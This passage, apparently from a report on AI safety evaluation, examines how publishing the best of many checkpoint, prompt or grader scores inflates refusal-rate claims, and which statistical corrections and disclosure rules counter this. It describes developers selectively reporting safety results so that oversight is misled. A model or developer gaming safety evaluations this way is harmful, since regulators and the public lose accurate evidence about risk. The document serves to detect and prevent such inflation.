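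Testing on fresh requests shows how the chosen configuration performs on requests of that kind. The score can still mislead if the system prompt is unlike those in real use or the grader is lenient. A set of fresh requests also protects against selection only once. If the developer changes the model after a disappointing score and tests it on the same requests again, those requests have become part of the selection. Hu and Tang found this when their models became tuned to the second half of a split test.

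### Scoring a whole shortlist of prompts

The result from a single split depends on which requests fall in which half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this dependence with SIREN, a method for developers who search automatically for a good prompt. After the search, the developer freezes a shortlist of prompts and runs all of them on a separate pool of test items. SIREN splits this pool at random into two halves, weights each prompt according to its score on the first half, and calculates the weighted average of the scores on the second. It does this ten times and averages the results. It then randomly reweights the test items to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from choosing the weights, without rerunning the search.

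The weights are proportional to e^(score/τ), where scores run from 0 to 1 and Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1. This spreads the weight almost evenly, so a prompt that scores 93% gets only 3% more weight than one that scores 90%. With this setting, SIREN therefore estimates roughly the average performance of the shortlist rather than the performance of its best prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used two search methods, random search and a prompt-optimising program called DSPy, at four search budgets. The table shows how many points each way of reporting was above or below a reference value, which they calculated for SIREN's own weighting rule from 100,000 random splits.

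| Subject and search method | Best score on the whole pool | Best prompt chosen on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The scores in the middle column, also averaged over ten splits, come from held-out items, so reusing items does not inflate them. They exceed the reference mainly because the best prompt is better than a near-average of the shortlist. Luck adds roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points to the best score in every row, based on the difference between the first two columns. This slightly overstates the luck, because choosing on half the items finds a somewhat worse prompt. The winner's curse was therefore much smaller than the 3.06 points in the first row.

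The same caution applies to verdicts on whether the search improved on the default prompt. For mathematics with random search, the verdict based on the best score matched the reference in 21 of 44 cases, and SIREN's matched in 42. But in some of the 23 cases where the best score's verdict did not match, the chosen prompt may have beaten the default even though the shortlist as a whole did not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons reflect both estimation error and differences between reporting rules.

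Even weighting can make intervals more reliable. When the candidates were nearly tied in a simulation, intervals based on always choosing the top one contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for intervals based on SIREN's weights. A small change in the scores can replace the top candidate but barely changes the weights.

For refusals, SIREN would suit an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves across a shortlist of plausible system prompts. The evaluator would have to run every shortlisted prompt on requests not used in the search. A company that ships one system prompt would learn more from rescoring that prompt on fresh requests.

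### Allowing for the fact that this checkpoint won

If there are no fresh requests, an analyst can still widen the error bar, most easily with a Bonferroni correction. For the best of 20 scores on the 400-request test, the correction increases the usual 95% margin from 2.9 points to 4.5. The interval then contains the winner's true rate at least 95% of the time, averaged over all the checkpoints that might have won.

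That average can hide poor performance in the cases that matter most. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate was four standard errors better than the rest, and calculated 90% intervals for the winner. The table shows how often those intervals contained the winner's true value.

| Interval | All contests | Good candidate won | Another candidate won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 93.6% | 0% |
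| Bonferroni | 98.3% | 100% | 81.1% |

A Bonferroni-corrected interval contains the true score more often than intended when the best candidate is selected, and less often when a weaker one is. Neufeld and colleagues argue that an interval should be reliable for whichever candidate was chosen, which they call conditional coverage. They accept that others may reasonably prefer the weaker guarantee that Bonferroni provides. Conditional coverage suits safety tests better because it also holds when a weak checkpoint wins by luck.

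To achieve conditional coverage, the analyst works out how the winner's score would be distributed given that it won. If the errors are independent and normal, this distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The interval contains every true rate for which the published score would not be extreme on that cut-off curve. For a winning score of 93% on the 400-request test, with a standard error of 1.5 points, this method gives the following 95% intervals.

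| Runner-up's score | Interval for the winner's true rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 89.4% to 95.9% |
| 92% | 84.5% to 95.8% |
| 92.75% | About 60% to 95.0% |

The calculation does not use the number of checkpoints. If a developer published only its two best scores, a reader could still work out the interval, at least when errors are independent.

If the winner is well ahead, its interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, which runs from 90.1% to 95.9%. But if the runner-up refused just one request fewer, the interval is too wide to be useful, because it cannot rule out even a true rate of 60%. A checkpoint with that rate would almost never score above the runner-up's 92.75%, but if it did, its score would probably be only just above, as 93% is. Because the method takes the win as given, it does not count the improbability of that win as evidence against the 60% rate. Checkpoints from one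 training run often finish close together, so this problem would be frequent with safety scores. The method also requires the developer to have chosen by a rule that the analyst can write down, which excludes a choice that emerged from informal discussion.

Choosing slightly at random makes the intervals much shorter. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, give each candidate a probability of selection proportional to

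e^(score / (τ × spread))

where the spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. With a small τ, the top scorer usually wins, but a close rival sometimes does. The analyst knows these probabilities exactly and can use them to correct the interval. Setting τ to q/ln(k) ensures that the chosen candidate's score is on average no more than q spreads below the top one. For 20 checkpoints with a spread of 1.8 points and q = 0.1, the developer would give up at most 0.18 points of measured refusal rate on average.

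In a simulated example, Bakshi and colleagues found that intervals from the cut-off method were about six times as long as theirs. Splitting the data gave intervals closer in length to theirs, but it chose noticeably worse candidates. Their method has the same guarantee as the cut-off method and needs all the candidates' scores. It works only if the developer uses the random rule to make the choice, so it cannot correct the score of a checkpoint already picked because it ranked first.

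## What a report must disclose

A developer knows how many configurations it scored and why it published the one it did, so it could answer most questions about selection in a few sentences. Whether it volunteers this information depends partly on how readers interpret its absence from a report.

### When silence counts as bad news

*Unravelling* is the usual name for an economic argument that firms will reveal even unflattering facts without a law requiring them to. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, and Milgrom about a salesman who can leave facts out but cannot lie about them.

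Suppose many developers have each run one refusal test, everyone knows this, and anyone can check a published score. The scores are spread evenly between 80% and 100%. If no developer published, readers would assume each had scored 90%, so every developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Readers would then assume an average of 85% for those still silent, which gives everyone above 85% a reason to publish. The average for the rest falls to 82.5%, and this continues until only developers who scored 80% have nothing to gain, so readers can infer that any developer who hasn't published scored 80%.

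The argument assumes readers know there is a result to hide. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that it fails if a firm may have no information. In the example, suppose half the developers had never run the test and their models were just as good on average. Developers with scores above about 88.3% would still publish, but those with lower scores could stay silent and be mistaken for developers who had never run the test.

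Choosing among several results creates the same problem, because readers see one score and don't know whether others exist. Suppose readers think a developer is equally likely to have run the 400-request test once or twice, with fresh requests each time. A developer that scored 93% and 91% gains slightly by publishing both, since together the scores favour a true refusal rate of 93% over 90% by 3.8 to 1. If the second score was 90.75% or lower, the developer does better to hide it.

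A reader who sees 93% alone must allow for a hidden second score below some cutoff t. The likelihood ratio is

7.4 × [0.5 + F₁(t)] / [0.5 + F₀(t)]

The 0.5 accounts for the possibility that the developer ran only one test, and F(t) for the possibility that a second test scored below the cutoff. The cutoff is about 90.9%, the second score at which the developer is indifferent between publishing and hiding it. There, F is 0.085 for the higher rate and 0.735 for the lower, and the ratio is about 3.5. A developer that ran only one test therefore loses half the evidential value of its result, because it cannot show that it didn't run a second.

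Unravelling could still lead developers to disclose how many tests they ran, but it doesn't, because outsiders cannot check the number. Every developer that publishes a score has run at least one test, so readers know there is a number to disclose. If readers could also check it, developers that ran one test would gain by announcing it, then those that ran two, and silence would come to suggest a large number.

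### The facts that a reader needs

A report should first disclose the number of configurations, k, because it sets the exponent in the best-of-k formula. This count should include every configuration whose test score somebody saw before choosing, even those the team soon abandoned. Separate counts for checkpoints, prompt variants, grader versions and repeat runs are more useful than one total, because choosing a better checkpoint may benefit users but choosing a lenient grader doesn't.

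A report can give an upper limit on k, the number of tries, instead of an exact count. Each extra try weakens the evidence from a best-of-k score, so the limit sets a minimum strength for that evidence. If a developer says it tried at most three configurations with the same true rate, a published score of 93% favours a true rate of 93% over one of 90% by at least 1.9 to 1, even if the errors were independent.

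Readers also need to know how the developer produced the candidates, because tuning repeatedly against the same requests can inflate a score more than choosing once among finished checkpoints. It is just as important to know how similar the candidates are, because the unpublished scores of near-copies add little information.

The report must also disclose the rule for choosing which score to publish, since the highest of several scores is very different evidence from the lowest. It must say when the rule was set, because a developer that has already seen the scores can usually find a respectable rule that picks the one it likes. For example, it could defend publishing the score from the final checkpoint, from the checkpoint with the best balance of skills, or from the run with the public system prompt. If it decides after seeing all three scores, it may in effect be publishing the best of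 three.

If a full table of scores is too long, their average and spread are a good substitute. Suppose a developer publishes 93% as the highest score of eight checkpoints and adds that the eight scores averaged 91.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the errors are independent, chance would produce a spread of about 1.5 points, so there is no sign of real differences and the best estimate for the published checkpoint is 91.0%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, chance would produce a spread of only 0.8 points. About half of the checkpoint's 2-point lead over the average would then be real, and the estimate would be 92.1%. Both estimates include any error that all eight scores share.

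Item-level results, meaning the mark each checkpoint received on each request, would show which estimate is nearer the truth and how often the checkpoints disagree. They also let a reader compute a proper standard error when the test repeats requests in several languages. A developer can release them without releasing the test, because the table can identify each request by just a number and a policy area. For eight checkpoints and 400 requests, the file would hold only 3,200 marks.

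The report must also identify the tested checkpoint and state whether the public uses the same one. If the two differ, no formula converts one checkpoint's score into the other's, so a reader needs either a new test or evidence from the developer that the later training made little difference.

### What the reporting standards ask for

The most detailed standard for these purposes is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Reviewers award one point, half a point or nothing for each of its 28 criteria. The team notes that companies have tested many private variants on capability leaderboards, and warns that "similar concerns might arise in a safety context".

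*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of a model's results that developers can fill in quickly and non-experts can read. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a separate project that gathers published results from many sources into one searchable record.

The fourth document, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), has legal weight because companies can choose to use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. The Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting had 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

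The table compares three of these documents on the facts listed above. The EU column covers Measures 7.1 to 7.3, which set out most of what a company must tell the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

| Fact | STREAM | EvalCards template | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of configurations scored | Only the number of runs behind the published statistics | No entry | No count, but "all results" relevant to systemic risk |
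| How the candidates arose | Methods for drawing out the model's abilities, including how the team designed its prompts | Prompting method for each score | Methods for drawing out the model's abilities |
| Reporting rule and its date | Reason for the choice of statistic; whether the team set its thresholds before the test | No entry | No entry |
| Spread or table of scores | Error margins, and results under other conditions or a statement that there were none | Separate columns for different prompting methods | Comparison of scores across versions and settings |
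| Item-level results | One example question and answer | No entry | At least five random samples per test, and more on request |
| Whether the tested model is the released one | Yes, with an estimate of any difference | Name of the model | Description of the released versions |

None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers how many checkpoints or prompt variants a developer scored before choosing. One criterion is "Does the report specify the exact model version(s) tested?" Listing every version tried would reveal the number of checkpoints, but a developer could reasonably list only the versions behind its published figures.

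STREAM's most relevant criterion calls for results under alternative conditions, such as different safeguards or tools. McCaslin and colleagues give preventing "cherry-picking" as one reason. A developer that tested no alternatives must say so explicitly, which gives others a claim to check. The criterion covers major variations that matter for safety, so it probably would not cover selection among ten checkpoints from the same training run.

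A developer can also earn full marks under STREAM without setting its thresholds or registering its interpretation before the test, as long as it discloses that it did neither. The disclosure is still useful because readers then know to be more careful.

The EvalCards template is too short for most of this. In the completed example for OLMo 2, an open model, the safety section consists of one score, 80.6 on the Tülu 3 Safety suite. Developers can add details in footnotes, but the template doesn't prompt them to mention other attempts.

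Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and produced a framework that includes preregistration, pilot tests and held-out data. For their working system, though, they kept only items likely to appear in published documents, because they found that evaluators rarely fill in forms that ask for unpublished information. They leave "pre-run protocol commitments, pilot runs" and similar decisions to separate registration systems. This is realistic, but a record built from published results will also lack whatever those results leave out.

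The EU Code has the strongest requirement. Measure 7.3 calls for "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", with a comparison of scores "across the model versions, and across the evaluation settings". Read literally, that would include the scores of rejected checkpoints on a weapons test, so readers would not need to estimate the effect of selection. But the company decides which results are relevant. The Code also allows lighter tests during development, and Measure 7.3 does not specify whether the report must include their results. A refusal score for everyday harmful requests may fall outside systemic risk.

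The requirement for random samples is worth copying elsewhere, because a company that chooses the five transcripts can choose flattering ones. Five random transcripts give the regulator a small but unbiased sample of the model's answers.

Most of this information goes to the regulator. The company must give the AI Office its full report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and that summary can be "high-level" and leave out commercially sensitive details. The regulator is therefore better placed to calculate a likelihood ratio than before the Code existed, but an ordinary reader of a system card may not be.

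### What developers publish now

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. The results cover AI benchmarks in general, so the figures for safety tests alone may differ. If developers often omit basic settings for published runs, few are likely to describe their unpublished runs.

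Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had measured the same thing, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, so they don't measure selection, but they do show that readers often can't tell from a single reported score what another team would find.

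Documentation for open models covers safety in even less detail. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Three-quarters had some safety-specific content, but much of it was general warnings that the model may produce harmful text, with no description of any test.

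### Registering the plan in advance

A developer can avoid many questions about selection by registering its plan before the test. The plan would name the requests, the grader, the system prompt and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and commit the developer to publishing the result. Medical researchers and social scientists already do this. A reader who trusts the registration can treat the published score as the result of a single planned test.

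A registered plan can allow for most of the changes that developers might cite as an objection to registration. A team finds faults in its grader, adds requests after a new kind of attack appears, and can't know months ahead which checkpoint it will release. The plan can specify "the release candidate" without identifying it, and it needs to cover only the final test, so the team can still experiment during training. The final test must then use requests that played no part in those experiments.

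Errors will still turn up after registration, as when OpenAI found that it had misconfigured Astra's health evaluations. A team can correct such an error in a dated amendment and publish both the original and corrected values. McCaslin and colleagues accept later changes of interpretation as long as the developer acknowledges them.

A developer can register a plan without showing it to competitors. STREAM counts a plan as registered if the developer shared it with a credible third party, such as a government AI institute. A developer that wants a public record can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the request list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the requests, but the developer can later use it to prove that it ran the list it had registered.

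Registration does not show whether the developer had already run the test. A medical trial leaves traces because it needs patients and hospitals, but a developer can run a refusal test on its own computers in an afternoon, see a good score, and register the plan the next morning. It could also register several plans and draw attention to the one that worked, although a public register would expose the others. Registration is therefore most convincing when somebody else supplies the test requests or can inspect the developer's logs.

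### Having someone else run the test

An independent evaluator can do more than registration can by testing the released model once on its own unpublished requests and publishing the result, whatever it is. This provides a held-out confirmation that doesn't require readers to trust the developer's count of earlier attempts.

A re-run can provide an unbiased score, but a single disappointing one would seldom prove that the developer had selected the published result. This is because two tests with 400 different requests each typically differ by about 2.1 points through luck alone when the true rate is 90%, and choosing the best of 20 independent scores inflates the result by only 2.8 points on average.

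Several terms in the EU Code would help. Under Measure 3.5, companies give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model are exempt. Companies may not train on the evaluators' inputs or the resulting outputs without permission, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Because this access starts after release, the findings can correct a published score but cannot inform the decision to release.

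Test requests are the main running cost. An evaluator that sends them through a developer's servers reveals them to the developer, whatever the contract forbids, so a cautious evaluator would retire them afterwards. With 2,000 requests and 400 used per test, it could test five models before it needed new requests. The requests would last longer if the test ran on a computer that the developer cannot monitor, but the developer would then have to trust the evaluator with its model.

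Choosing among evaluators can also reintroduce selection, for example if a company commissions five assessments and publishes only the most favourable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for friendly auditors. The EU Code also offers some protection by requiring a company to include any available reports from the outside evaluators involved in its required tests, as far as confidentiality allows. An evaluator that lets a developer resubmit an improved model should publish the number of submissions, a count of candidates that it can vouch for itself.

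Audits of a developer's records could make its count of test runs believable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes, records of computing use and internal decisions, and to interview staff. These sources would reveal many unreported test runs. At the lower levels of assurance in their scheme, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two of the four levels technically and organisationally infeasible at present.

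Independent results also go out of date, because a developer may change a model, its system prompt or its safeguards within weeks of the test. The team therefore proposes that each audit state the conditions under which its findings hold, and that the findings expire automatically when those conditions change.

### Reasons for holding results back

Developers have good reasons not to publish every intermediate result. Competitors can learn how a company trains its models from a sequence of checkpoint scores. Details of successful attacks can help people repeat them, and an example answer on a weapons test may itself be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much more outside scrutiny, accept that many details are confidential for legitimate reasons. They also point out that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

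These reasons are much stronger for some facts on the list than for others. A request that defeats a model's safeguards may need to stay secret, but the number of checkpoints that answered it is much less sensitive. If even the number would reveal too much, the developer could follow STREAM's procedure for sensitive details and give it to an independent party, which would confirm in the published report that it had received the information. Readers would learn a lot from a statement that the evaluator had seen all the scores and that the published one was the lowest, even though it would reveal no other score.

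Scores from early checkpoints can also mislead. A half-trained checkpoint may fail a refusal test because the team hasn't yet taught it to refuse, and a newspaper could present its score as a scandal about the released model. The developer can address this by reporting such checkpoints separately and explaining that they were never candidates for release. It can leave them out of the count if it would not have published their scores whatever they were, but not if it excluded them only because they scored badly.

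A developer may be at a disadvantage if it is the only one to disclose. If one company reports that its 93% is the best of six checkpoints and a rival reports 93% without saying how many it tried, a hurried reader will trust the rival more, even though the rival may have tried 30. This discourages both disclosure and thorough testing, and it is the strongest argument for a common requirement. Until such a requirement exists, readers should treat an unreported count as unknown instead of assuming that the developer made only one attempt.

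The facts needed for a first estimate fit in one line beside the headline score: the number of configurations, the reporting rule and its date, the average and spread of the scores, and whether the tested checkpoint is the released one. The item-level marks can go in a separate file, which most readers won't open. The disclosure should be short because system cards already contain dozens of scores, and a full history of each would bury the important ones. Dhar and colleagues ask for reports that are "easy to write" and easy to read, and McCaslin and colleagues note that safety teams write under severe time pressure.
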